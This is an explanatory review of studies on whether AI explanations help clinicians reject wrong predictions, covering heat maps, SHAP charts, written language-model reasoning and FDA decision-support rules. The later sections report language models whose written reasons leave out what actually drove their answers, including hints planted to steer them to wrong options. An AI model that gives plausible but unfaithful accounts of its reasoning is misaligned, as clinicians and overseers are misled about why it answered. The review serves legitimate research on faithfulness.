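A hospital can also use the two approaches together. A deep network could measure the extent of damage in a retinal photograph, and a GA2M could combine that measurement with age, blood sugar and blood pressure to predict risk. An eye specialist could check the measurement against the photograph, and any clinician could see how much the measurement added to the predicted risk. The network's calculations would still be hard to trace, but the hospital would use the network only to measure the damage, which an additive model can't do.

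## Do explanations help clinicians notice a wrong prediction?

A hospital that uses a deep network relies on clinicians to catch the network's mistakes. Researchers call it overreliance when a clinician follows a model's wrong advice. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Several experiments have tested whether clinicians who see an explanation reject wrong predictions.

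In one of the largest studies of this question, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure. Each description included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were causes, since a patient could have more than one. Their accuracy was the share of these judgments that were correct.

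Each clinician assessed two patients without help and then six with a model's predictions. The predictions came from a standard model for three of the six patients and from deliberately biased models for the other three. One biased model, for example, predicted pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or older. A randomly chosen half of the clinicians also saw a heat map, a colored overlay marking the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced the prediction.

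| Model | Explanation | Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0% (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard | Heat map | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased | None | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased | Heat map | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heat maps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not. The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heat maps may have helped somewhat or done slight harm. Even a benefit of 7.2 points would have left clinicians about 4 points less accurate than they were without the model.

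The Hospitalist reports that most of the loss was in specificity, meaning clinicians diagnosed diseases the patients did not have. In one example from the University of Michigan, the patient had no pneumonia and the heat map highlighted areas outside the lungs, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia.

### Why the heat maps did not help

Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the research team expected participants to notice that the model was using irrelevant parts of the X-ray and to stop relying on the model. To explain why this did not happen, Jabbour said in the University of Michigan account that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

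The age-biased model's heat map highlighted bones, because bone density falls with age. A clinician had to notice that the highlighting was in the wrong place, conclude that the model was at fault, and then set aside its prediction. But a heat map marks a location without showing what the model found there. A clinician who believes that networks can detect patterns invisible to people might reasonably assume that this one had found something useful in the bones.

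The experiment has limits. It was an online survey of relatively young participants (median age 34) who decide on treatment. Radiologists might have understood the heat maps better. Half of the predictions came from biased models, probably a much higher share than in a hospital that tests its software. Rarer errors would do less damage overall, but clinicians might also be less alert to them.

### Lists of reasons for treatment advice

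Explanations for models that use tables of patient data are usually lists of inputs. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 US clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. Five experts had scored 24 drugs for each patient, with 1 for the best choices, 0.5 for fair ones and 0 for the worst.

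Each clinician made five choices without advice and 12 with a recommendation. Eight of the recommendations were good and four were bad. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and presented them as the output of machine-learning models. Some came without an explanation. Others came with a placebo, a sentence stating only that the advice was based on the patient's diagnosis codes. The rest came with either a list of four facts from the patient's history that had contributed to the recommendation or a set of experts' rules of thumb, such as favoring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia.

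| Explanation | Average score with good advice | Average score with bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| List of contributing facts | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Experts' rules of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Without any advice, clinicians scored 0.357. They scored lowest when bad advice came with a list of facts, the only combination significantly worse than no advice. The differences among the four kinds of explanation were not significant, so the experiment doesn't prove that lists increase overreliance. But it also provides no evidence that lists reduce it, since clinicians who read the empty placebo sentence did at least as well.

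Good advice barely helped clinicians either. They scored 0.356 with it, almost exactly what they scored without advice, although the recommendations alone would have scored 0.667. Their confidence was nearly the same with good and bad advice, at 3.65 and 3.62 out of 5, so they had little reason to ask for a second opinion when the advice was bad.

Clinicians can also do worse by ignoring the model. Those who said they were extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for those who were not familiar with it at all. But clinicians with greater familiarity also tended to be less accurate, as one would expect when two-thirds of the advice is good. The accuracy scores also depend on the experts' opinions. Several antidepressants are often reasonable for the same patient, so a low-scoring choice is not necessarily as serious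 as a missed pneumonia.

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) studied how 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of intravenous fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Depending on the case, the doctors saw the patient's data alone or with the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI recommendation, or an AI recommendation and a list of the most important inputs.

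The AI recommendation alone shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 milliliters per hour, compared with 85 when it came with a list. Vasopressor doses shifted by the same amount in both cases. The list therefore had no noticeable added influence. Because nobody knows the best dose for these patients, the experiment can't show whether either shift was an improvement.

Some of the doctors said the listed inputs did not seem physiologically plausible. Nagendran and colleagues point out that a model may be useful because it finds patterns doctors don't know, but its explanations will then look strange to them. A strange explanation can therefore indicate either a fault in the model or a real pattern that is new to doctors, and a list of inputs doesn't help a doctor tell which.

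### Unsafe advice in a simulated ward

Doctors did much better in a more realistic setting. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) studied 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor prescribed fluid and a vasopressor for six patients with sepsis, before and after seeing an AI recommendation. Four recommendations were safe, and two were unsafe because the doses were extremely high or low. Each recommendation came with four kinds of explanation, including the five most important inputs and the most influential training examples.

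The researchers asked the doctors whether they would intervene if a machine were about to give the recommended doses automatically. The doctors said they would stop 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations, or 92 percent counting the cases where they asked for a senior colleague's opinion.

The doctors would also have stopped 29 percent of the safe recommendations. If one recommendation in 20 were unsafe, then out of every 1,000, doctors would stop about 42 unsafe and 276 safe ones, and let about eight unsafe ones through. Stopping a safe dose may do little harm if the doctor's preferred dose is also reasonable, but the stopped safe doses show that many of the rejections did not depend on detecting an error.

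The explanations seem to have played little part. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analyzed where the doctors looked, using data from the 19 whose eye-tracking glasses worked. Their eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe, but almost all of the extra looks were at the recommendation itself. For the explanations, the averages were 94 and 75, a difference too small to confirm with so few doctors. The doctors also didn't look back at the chart or monitor significantly more often after unsafe advice.

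The doctors probably recognized the extreme doses from experience. But they all saw explanations, so the experiment can't show whether they would have caught fewer unsafe recommendations without the explanations. It also doesn't show how well they would detect less extreme errors.

Doctors may also reject a recommendation and still be influenced by it. Festor and colleagues measured the influence of advice as

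influence = (final dose − initial dose) / (advised dose − initial dose)

A doctor who plans to give 100 milliliters per hour, sees a recommendation of 200 and settles on 150 has moved halfway to the recommendation, which gives an influence score of 0.5. The scores for safe and unsafe recommendations did not differ significantly, although doctors said they would stop most of the unsafe ones. The doctors most influenced by unsafe recommendations also tended to ask for a second opinion, which is somewhat reassuring.

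### Liking, agreeing and deciding better

An explanation may appeal to clinicians, make them agree with the model more often, or help them make better decisions, and these effects are easy to confuse. An experiment can test whether explanations help clinicians catch errors only if it includes some wrong predictions and a way to establish the right answers.

Brown and colleagues measured mainly how clinicians felt about the explanations. The 39 nurses and physicians reported more trust in a deep network with each of the three types of explanation tested, and attribution charts had the strongest effect. But the network rated all five patients as high-risk, and an expert clinician had confirmed that they would appear high-risk, so the study did not test whether explanations lead clinicians to trust a false alarm.

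Clinicians may also like an explanation because it matches what they already believe. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular staff strongly supported SHAP charts, and many said the charts fitted their experience. One staff member would have guessed that NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, was the most relevant input. Another said they did not know what a SHAP value was. A chart with familiar inputs is weak evidence that a model uses them sensibly. For example, the two arrhythmia models have identical SHAP charts but predict different risks once someone corrects the potassium.

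The format of an explanation may matter more than its content. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with Occlusion-1, a method that removes one input at a time and records how much the prediction changes. In the arrhythmia network, Occlusion-1 would give potassium 2.5 instead of SHAP's 1.5. Members of the public and medical students said they understood and trusted Occlusion-1 more. But when the researchers took format into account, this difference remained only between Occlusion-1 shown as text and SHAP shown as a chart.

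How useful doctors find an explanation doesn't predict how they use it, either. The 86 intensive-care doctors rated how useful their lists were, but these ratings did not correlate with how closely they followed the advice. In the simulated ward, doctors who rated an explanation as more useful did not look at it more often.

In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), clinicians accepted a system's advice more readily when it came with a clinical explanation than when it came alone or with a SHAP chart. This helps when the advice is correct, but the same explanation could make clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. Agreement is easier to measure than the quality of a decision, so a hospital or vendor might mistake a rise in agreement for success.

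Clinicians can agree with most predictions even when many are wrong. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025), ten clinicians in Pavia, Italy, each reviewed predictions of whether ten covid-19 patients needed to be in hospital. Five of the ten predictions were wrong, but the clinicians agreed with 86 percent on average. Even if they accepted every correct prediction, they must also have accepted 72 percent of the wrong ones.

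The clinicians preferred SHAP to the two other kinds of explanation, mainly for its simplicity. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what doctors had decided during the pandemic, and some of those decisions may have been mistaken. The clinicians saw the correct predictions first, which may have led them to trust the later ones. Since everyone saw explanations, the study doesn't show whether explanations raised or lowered agreement with the predictions.

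Clinicians can also agree with a tool more often while trusting it less. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024) asked 121 telehealth providers to diagnose strep throat from smartphone photographs. The providers were more accurate with an AI prediction and supporting information than with the Centor score, a standard checklist of symptoms. They agreed with the AI more often but reported trusting it less, and they requested more confirmatory tests.

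The AI was correct for every patient in that experiment, so agreeing with it always led to the right diagnosis. No group saw the AI's predictions without supporting information, so how much the explanations contributed to the gain is unknown.

Explanations can make clinicians more confident without making them more accurate. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested a system with risk charts, lists of important inputs and written recommendations from a language model. Sixteen kidney and pregnancy specialists found their work less demanding with the system and felt more confident in their diagnoses, but their accuracy was about the same as without it. The lower workload is a benefit, but the added confidence may be harmful if it leads clinicians to check difficult cases less carefully.

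### Where explanations may help

In some studies, clinicians made slightly better decisions with explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of image models. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons had an accuracy of 82.5 percent alone, 87.7 percent with AI predictions, and 88.5 percent with both predictions and explanations. With 35 participants, the 0.8-point gain from adding explanations could easily be due to chance.

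Explanations may help people working outside their specialty more. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, correct advice with explanations considerably helped physicians who were not X-ray specialists. According to Nagendran and colleagues, the study showed that explanations improved accuracy among non-specialists but not among specialists. A mark on an X-ray may direct a physician to an abnormality that they would have missed but can recognize once they look at it. This is a good reason to show explanations, but it concerns using correct advice rather than detecting errors.

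Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023) found more varied effects in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, a study of 23 health professionals deciding whether to admit cancer patients with covid-19. For the first five patients, participants saw only a model's score and recommendation. For the next five, they also saw a SHAP chart and a plot comparing the patient with earlier patients, whose outcomes were marked in color.

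Wysocki and colleagues report that explanations reduced automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without looking for evidence against it. Explanations also helped in ambiguous cases and gave less experienced staff knowledge they lacked. But for a significant group of participants, explanations increased effort, overreliance and confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes.

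These findings are compatible because people may use the same chart differently. A doctor who already wants to send a patient home may be reassured by bars that point toward discharge, while another may notice that something important is missing from the same chart.

That second use of a chart was relevant to two of the ten patients. The model predicted only how severe covid-19 was likely to become, so it wrongly recommended discharge for patients who needed admission because of their cancer treatment. A SHAP chart can't show the influence of information the model never received, but a doctor who knows that a patient recently had chemotherapy can see that it isn't among the listed inputs. Doctors don't need to understand hidden units or interactions to do this, and it may be one of the most practical uses of such a list.

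The evidence that explanations reduced automation bias is weak, though. There were only two wrong recommendations, one without an explanation and one with an explanation. They concerned different patients, and everyone saw them in the same order. The second error may have been easier to spot, or participants may have become more suspicious by then. Explanations did not significantly change participants' trust, satisfaction or sense of understanding the model. The result closest to significance was an increase in how much the model helped when participants were unsure what to do (p = 0.056).

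Experience also affects how clinicians use an explanation. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, junior clinicians used the charts to organize their analysis, while senior clinicians examined the data more actively and challenged the system's reasoning. The senior clinicians took slightly longer, though total time did not differ significantly from working without the system.

Doctors can sometimes overcome bad advice without detailed explanations. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical-care physicians advice on six complex decisions from an AI system that performed poorly in complex cases. If the physicians had always followed its recommendations, 31.8 percent of their choices would have been optimal. Those who saw simple recommendations chose optimally 56.3 percent of the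 time, compared with 42.9 percent for those who saw a less prescriptive type of advice.

Sivaraman and colleagues think that the weak recommendations prompted physicians to reconsider their own assessments. The comparison with always following the system shows that these physicians often didn't follow its advice, but it doesn't establish that advice is better than none.

Doctors may have done better here and in the simulated ward because they were working in their own specialty and could judge the advice independently. The respiratory cases were hard to diagnose even without a model. Nagendran and colleagues also cite a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10 percent correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. If this pattern holds, clinicians will be worst at catching errors in the cases where they most need help. The tasks and types of error differed too much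 between experiments to be sure.

The type of explanation may also matter. Several studies in the review by Ud Din and colleagues linked better decisions to explanations that showed similar cases or used medical concepts. Attribution methods such as heat maps more often improved clinicians' opinions of a system, but their effects on decisions were less clear. Ud Din and colleagues call the evidence methodologically fragile and rate any study with fewer than ten clinicians as at high risk of bias. They also excluded 90 papers because no health professionals had evaluated the explanations. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), who studied how sonographers respond to predictions and explanations, write that the role of explanations in improving clinical decisions "remains poorly understood."

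### Did any study show clinicians the interactions?

The heat maps, lists and SHAP charts in these experiments all scored inputs or parts of an image separately, so none gave clinicians a score for the joint effect of two inputs.

The rules in the study by Brown and colleagues came closer. Under one rule, a patient whose lactate, heart rate, breathing rate and delivered oxygen were all above certain levels would probably remain above the alarm threshold whatever the other inputs were. Such a rule describes a combination of inputs but doesn't show whether they interact. Suppose the alarm threshold in the arrhythmia example is 40 percent. In both models, severely low potassium with a full dose of digoxin sets off the alarm, but neither does alone. Both models would therefore produce the same rule, although only the network contains an interaction in log-odds.

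Bergomi and colleagues also showed clinicians small decision trees fitted to patients similar to the one in question. A tree can reveal an interaction, for example if it splits patients by digoxin use only when potassium is low. But the clinicians saw the trees together with the other explanations, so the study can't show whether the trees helped them catch errors.

It is therefore unclear whether explanations fail because they leave out interactions or because clinicians make little use of any explanation. Many clinicians followed the biased models' predictions even though the heat maps showed an obvious fault unrelated to interactions, which suggests that leaving out interactions is not the whole problem. The placebo-sentence and eye-tracking results also suggest that clinicians may pay little attention to what an explanation contains.

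A trial could separate these possibilities by using errors that only an interaction score would reveal. Suppose that doctors monitor patients with low potassium who take digoxin so closely that few of them develop an arrhythmia. A network trained on their records might learn that the combination is fairly safe, just as the pneumonia models learned that asthma was protective:

| Patient | Log-odds | Predicted risk |
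|---|---|---|
| Normal potassium, no digoxin | −3 | 4.7% |
| Severely low potassium, no digoxin | −1.5 | 18.2% |
| Normal potassium, full dose | −1.5 | 18.2% |
| Severely low potassium, full dose | −2 | 11.9% |

For the patient with both risk factors, a SHAP chart would give potassium and digoxin +0.5 each. These scores look sensible because both inputs appear to raise the risk. A chart with a separate score for the pair would show +1.5 for each input and −2 for the combination. It could also include a note that, for a patient with severely low potassium, a full dose of digoxin lowers the predicted risk from 18.2 to 11.9 percent, which a cardiologist would have good reason to object to.

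The trial would randomly assign clinicians to see the prediction alone, with a SHAP chart, or with a chart that included the pair. Most predictions should be correct. The researchers should report separately how many wrong predictions clinicians reject and how many correct ones they accept, because a display that made clinicians distrust every prediction would also lead them to reject more of the wrong ones.

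A study could also show another group of clinicians charts with the wrong scores. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes such a test, in which researchers shuffled the scores among the inputs in ten cases without telling the doctors. If clinicians did equally well with real and shuffled scores, the chart's content could not be what helped them. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment outside medicine in which an explanation made people follow advice more closely, whether or not the explanation was good.

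The trial would need more participants than most of these studies had. If an interaction chart led clinicians to reject 45 percent of wrong predictions instead of 30 percent, the trial would need about 160 clinicians per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, assuming each clinician judged one wrong prediction. It would need fewer if each judged several.

The researchers should also limit the time participants spend on each patient. Participants in the study by Brown and colleagues averaged 48 minutes on a survey with five patients, far longer than a nurse can spend on a few alerts during a shift.

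## Is a model that explains itself in words easier to check?

Clinicians have to work out for themselves what scores and heat maps mean. A large language model can instead write reasons for its answer in ordinary sentences. Asked about a patient who takes digoxin and has severely low potassium, it might reply that the risk of arrhythmia is high because low potassium makes the heart more sensitive to digoxin. This explanation describes an interaction between the drug and the potassium level, which a list of single inputs cannot show.

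But the model's written explanation is not a record of how it computed the answer. A language model is a transformer, so it computes a diagnosis or a risk with non-linear units and attention, usually with billions of weights. It generates both the answer and the reasons in small pieces of text, running the network again for each piece. Because it was trained on a great deal of medical writing, it can produce a textbook reason for an answer that it computed in some other way.

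Reasons that a model writes after its answer cannot have influenced that answer. Many models write them first, as a "chain of thought," and this text then becomes part of the input for the answer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) explains that the extra steps let a model do more computation and can make it more accurate, but that the text may not represent the process behind the answer. Users often see only a summary of the chain of thought, sometimes written by a smaller model, or a label such as "analysing." Recent models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

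### What a reader can verify

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility (whether people find it coherent) and its utility (whether it helps them reach their goal). A written reason can be useful without being faithful, because a reader can check its claims directly.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) includes an exam question about the first dose of heparin for a 50-kilogram man with a suspected blood clot in the lung. The drug spreads through a volume of 60 milliliters per kilogram, and the target concentration is 0.5 units per milliliter, so the dose is 60 × 50 × 0.5 = 1,500 units. If a model writes out this calculation, a doctor can compare the weight with the chart and redo the multiplication. The dose is right even if the network only reproduced the answer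 from its training data. A SHAP score for body weight gives the doctor no comparable steps to check.

This kind of check can expose a false statement but not an omission. Suppose a language model has learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death in pneumonia patients. It might rate a patient with asthma as low risk and justify the rating with the patient's young age and normal oxygen level. Both facts would match the record and be medically relevant, so the doctor would have no reason to suspect that asthma had lowered the estimate.

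### Changing one fact at a time

To find omissions like this, researchers alter one fact in a case, see whether the answer changes, and see whether the written reasons mention that fact. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, did this with 30 patient cases from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing questions. They had a language model rewrite each case with one fact removed. Because a model may answer the same question differently each time, they collected 50 answers to each version and measured how far the answers shifted:

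effect = Σ q(y) · ln(q(y)/p(y))

Here p(y) is the share of answers that are option y in the original case, and q(y) is the share after the removal. If 90 percent of answers were "high risk" with digoxin in the record and 40 percent without it, the effect would be 0.4·ln(0.4/0.9) + 0.6·ln(0.6/0.1) = 0.75. If the shares stayed the same, the effect would be zero.

One case describes a 19-year-old woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice, insists that she is fat and refuses food. The question asks for the best long-term treatment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results for three of the facts were:

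| Fact | Effect on the answer | Explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |

A doctor who relied on these explanations would never learn that the woman's mental status had influenced the answer most.

Matton and colleagues summarize faithfulness as the correlation between a fact's effect and how often the explanations cite it, with 1 being a perfect match. Over the 30 cases, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. The uncertainty is large (0.01 to 0.59 for Claude), so the ranking is unreliable, but none came close to 1.

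Later tests used a simpler measure, the share of cited facts whose removal changes the answer. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were leading models in 2025, on 100 MedQA questions. Each model had to quote the passage behind every step of its reasoning. Blanking out a quoted passage changed the answer only about 10 percent of the time.

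In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) tested six mostly smaller models on 150 questions and found that 23.3 percent of removals changed the answer. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because when the researchers asked the same question ten times, the models gave the same answer only about 88 percent of the time on average.

It is also not always clear what they removed. In their example of a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect, three of the five cited concepts counted as necessary. Two of these, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism, were conclusions the model drew from the case, not findings described in it.

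Researchers can also add information to a question and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. Afolabi and colleagues added a hint that a particular wrong option was correct. GPT-5 then chose that option 74 percent of the time, Claude 80 percent and Gemini 85 percent, although the models had answered 86 to 92 percent of the questions correctly without hints. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, while GPT-5's and Gemini's almost never did.

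Models trained to follow instructions can be expected to follow a hint, but an explanation that leaves out the hint is clearly unfaithful. A mistaken diagnosis in a referral letter might influence a model in the same way. If the model repeats the diagnosis and supports it only with other findings, a doctor could mistake the answer for an independent second opinion.

### When the effect of one fact depends on another

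If removing the facts a model gives as its reasons rarely changes its answers, this is weaker evidence that its explanations are unfaithful than it seems, because facts can interact or duplicate each other. Suppose a model recommends heart monitoring whenever the risk predicted by the arrhythmia network exceeds a threshold, and gives low potassium and digoxin as its reasons. Removing a fact sets that input to zero.

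| Version of the case | Risk | Monitor if above 40%? | Monitor if above 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely low potassium, full dose of digoxin | 50% | Yes | Yes |
| Digoxin removed | 7.6% | No | Yes |
| Low potassium removed | 7.6% | No | Yes |
| Both removed | 4.7% | No | No |

With a threshold of 40 percent, removing either fact changes the recommendation, so the test counts both as necessary. If the threshold is 5 percent, removing only one does not change it, so the test counts both as irrelevant, even though the network, its calculation and the written reasons are the same. At this lower threshold, only removing both facts shows that they matter.

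*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) calls such facts "redundant justifications" and acknowledges that tests of one word at a time cannot measure them. Redundancy may also explain a result that Bolla and colleagues call a paradox. On average, 21.2 percent of removals changed the answer when it was originally correct, compared with 39.8 percent when it was wrong. They suspect that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and cite plausible reasons afterward. But exam cases usually contain several clues to the right diagnosis, so the others may be enough when one is removed. A wrong answer probably has less support, so a small change can more easily alter it.

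An interaction can also hide a fact's influence completely in some patients. With the 40 percent threshold, removing digoxin from the record of a patient with normal potassium never changes the recommendation. Someone who tested the model only on such patients would conclude that it ignores digoxin.

Removing facts in combination would solve the problem, but a long admission note has far too many combinations to test. Afolabi and colleagues blanked out only one passage at a time, so they describe their 10 percent as a lower bound. Matton and colleagues used a more sensitive measure, which detects when a fact makes an answer less likely without changing the answer itself, but they also removed only one fact at a time.

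### Can the reasons help predict the next answer?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, avoid artificial removals. They reason that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do with a similar case. They used seven datasets, including ones on heart disease, diabetes and the return of breast cancer. In the heart disease data, for example, a model judges whether a patient has the disease and explains its answer. A second language model then predicts what the first will answer for another real patient who differs in one or two features. It does this once without the explanation and once with it:

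gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80 to 85 percent, it removes a quarter of the errors, so the gain is 25 percent. Across 18 models, the gain ranged from 11 to 37 percent. Explanations from other models that had given the same answer helped less, which suggests that a model's own explanation contains some information specific to that model. However, 5 to 15 percent of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer.

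These results are compatible with the low scores in the removal tests. An explanation may name factors that generally affect a model's answers without identifying the ones that determined its answer for a particular patient. The predictors were also language models, so the experiment does not show how much a clinician would learn from the same text.

A clinician might instead ask the model what would change its answer. Purkayastha and colleagues asked six models to make a small, realistic change to a case so that a different, specified answer would become correct. Only 25.3 percent of 900 attempts succeeded. In a case about a young man with an inflamed bowel, GPT-4o mini changed the patient to a woman and then gave the same answer as before.

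MedGemma, a model trained for medicine, did best, succeeding in 63.3 percent of its attempts, although it answered 87.1 percent of the original questions correctly. The task may sometimes have been impossible, since the researchers took the first alternative on the list as the target. Also, language models rather than clinicians judged whether the changes were realistic. Still, running the altered case through the model is a safer way to find out what would change its answer than asking it.

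### How people respond to written reasons

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest medical experiment on written explanations. In it, 623 members of the public tried to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles in 12 photographs. An image classifier gave a prediction for each photograph, and ten of the 12 predictions were correct. Some participants saw only the prediction and the classifier's confidence in it, while others also saw a heat map, similar images or a written explanation.

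| What participants saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right (points) | Change when it was wrong (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations made people follow the classifier more, whether or not it was right. Participants still did better overall because the classifier was usually right. If the same effects held for a classifier that was right less than about 61 percent of the time, people with written explanations would do worse than with no AI.

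GPT-4V, a language model separate from the classifier, wrote the explanations to justify the classifier's output. When the classifier misclassified a harmless mole as melanoma, GPT-4V described the mole's shape in terms that fitted melanoma.

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians, who had to name the disease in a photograph without a list of options. Wrong predictions hardly affected their accuracy, which the researchers attribute to expertise. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes Xu's explanation that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training. But without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct only 11.5 percent of the time, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy by much.

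A comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task as the physicians gives better evidence that expertise matters, because more of the students were right only when the AI was right. Written explanations raised the physicians' accuracy by 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 for the prediction alone, but this difference could be due to chance. The explanations did help the physicians match their confidence to their accuracy.

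An experiment outside medicine distinguishes between following good advice and rejecting bad advice. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 2026) recruited 240 adults in Germany and Austria who had experience buying or evaluating used cars but were not professional dealers or appraisers. The participants judged whether cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI system that used photographs and technical specifications and was right 75 percent of the time.

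Written explanations increased appropriate reliance, defined here as the share of final decisions that were correct. Participants followed correct advice 74.6 percent of the time with explanations and 69.9 percent without. But they overrode wrong advice 37.7 percent of the time with explanations and 40.0 percent without, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations therefore improved decisions because most of the advice was correct, and there was no sign that they helped participants recognize wrong advice.

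Some participants also saw two separate assessments, one based on the photographs and one on the specifications. When the two agreed, people followed the advice more, although the system was no more accurate in those cases. A doctor might be similarly reassured if a model's readings of an X-ray and of the laboratory results pointed to the same diagnosis. But the experiment studied car buyers, so it can't show how often doctors would make this mistake.

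Lack and colleagues conclude that people should stop asking models to give users reasons for their outputs. They argue that step-by-step text makes software look like a competent reasoner and so encourages people to defer to it. The skin study's results for members of the public fit this argument. But without written reasons, a doctor would lose the chance to notice a wrong body weight or a drug the patient never took.

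That chance helps only if the doctor opens the chart. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 online workers decided whether to accept an AI system's verdicts on factual claims. They could open the documents behind each verdict and rated these documents their most useful source of information. They used the documents less often when they had a written explanation, but turned to them when the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed. If clinicians behave the same way, they will check the record less often when the written reasons are convincing, even if those reasons are wrong.

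## What should a clinician check before acting on a prediction?

US law exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device, on condition that a professional can "independently review the basis" of the advice. Congress set this condition in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from January, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. Software qualifies only if it meets four criteria:

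- It does not analyze medical images or signals such as an electrocardiogram.
- It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a laboratory result or a treatment guideline.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing the professional's judgment.
- It lets the professional review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The last criterion only helps to decide which software is exempt from regulation as a medical device, although people often take it to mean that every clinical model must be explainable. A model that fails it is a medical device, and the developer may still sell it by meeting the FDA's requirements for devices. A network that reads X-rays is a device because it analyzes images, however well anyone can explain it.

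Some of the FDA's examples involve the same drug and the same blood test as the arrhythmia model:

| Software | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin | Not a device, if the doctor can review the basis |
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules |
| Predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours from the same inputs | Device |
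| Assesses the likelihood of digoxin poisoning and indicates an antidote for patients at high risk | Device |
| Detects sepsis and raises an alarm | Device |

The potassium flag handles an interaction with a written rule that any doctor can read. COMPOSER's alerts resemble the last example. The FDA reasons that a professional who must act urgently is unlikely to have time to review a recommendation and is more likely to follow the software without question. Software for urgent decisions therefore fails the last criterion even if it is simple. Even the additive arrhythmia equation, with its two readable weights, would fail if a hospital used it to trigger emergency alarms.

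The law firm Covington points out that the FDA has not said exactly when a decision becomes urgent. A developer whose model predicts events over the next week has to guess whether the FDA would consider decisions based on those predictions urgent.

### Can a deep network pass the US test?

For software that isn't meant for urgent decisions, the FDA recommends that developers tell health professionals what the product is for, which patients it is meant for and which inputs it needs. Developers should also describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, what data they used and what results they got. For each patient, the software should flag missing or unexpected values.

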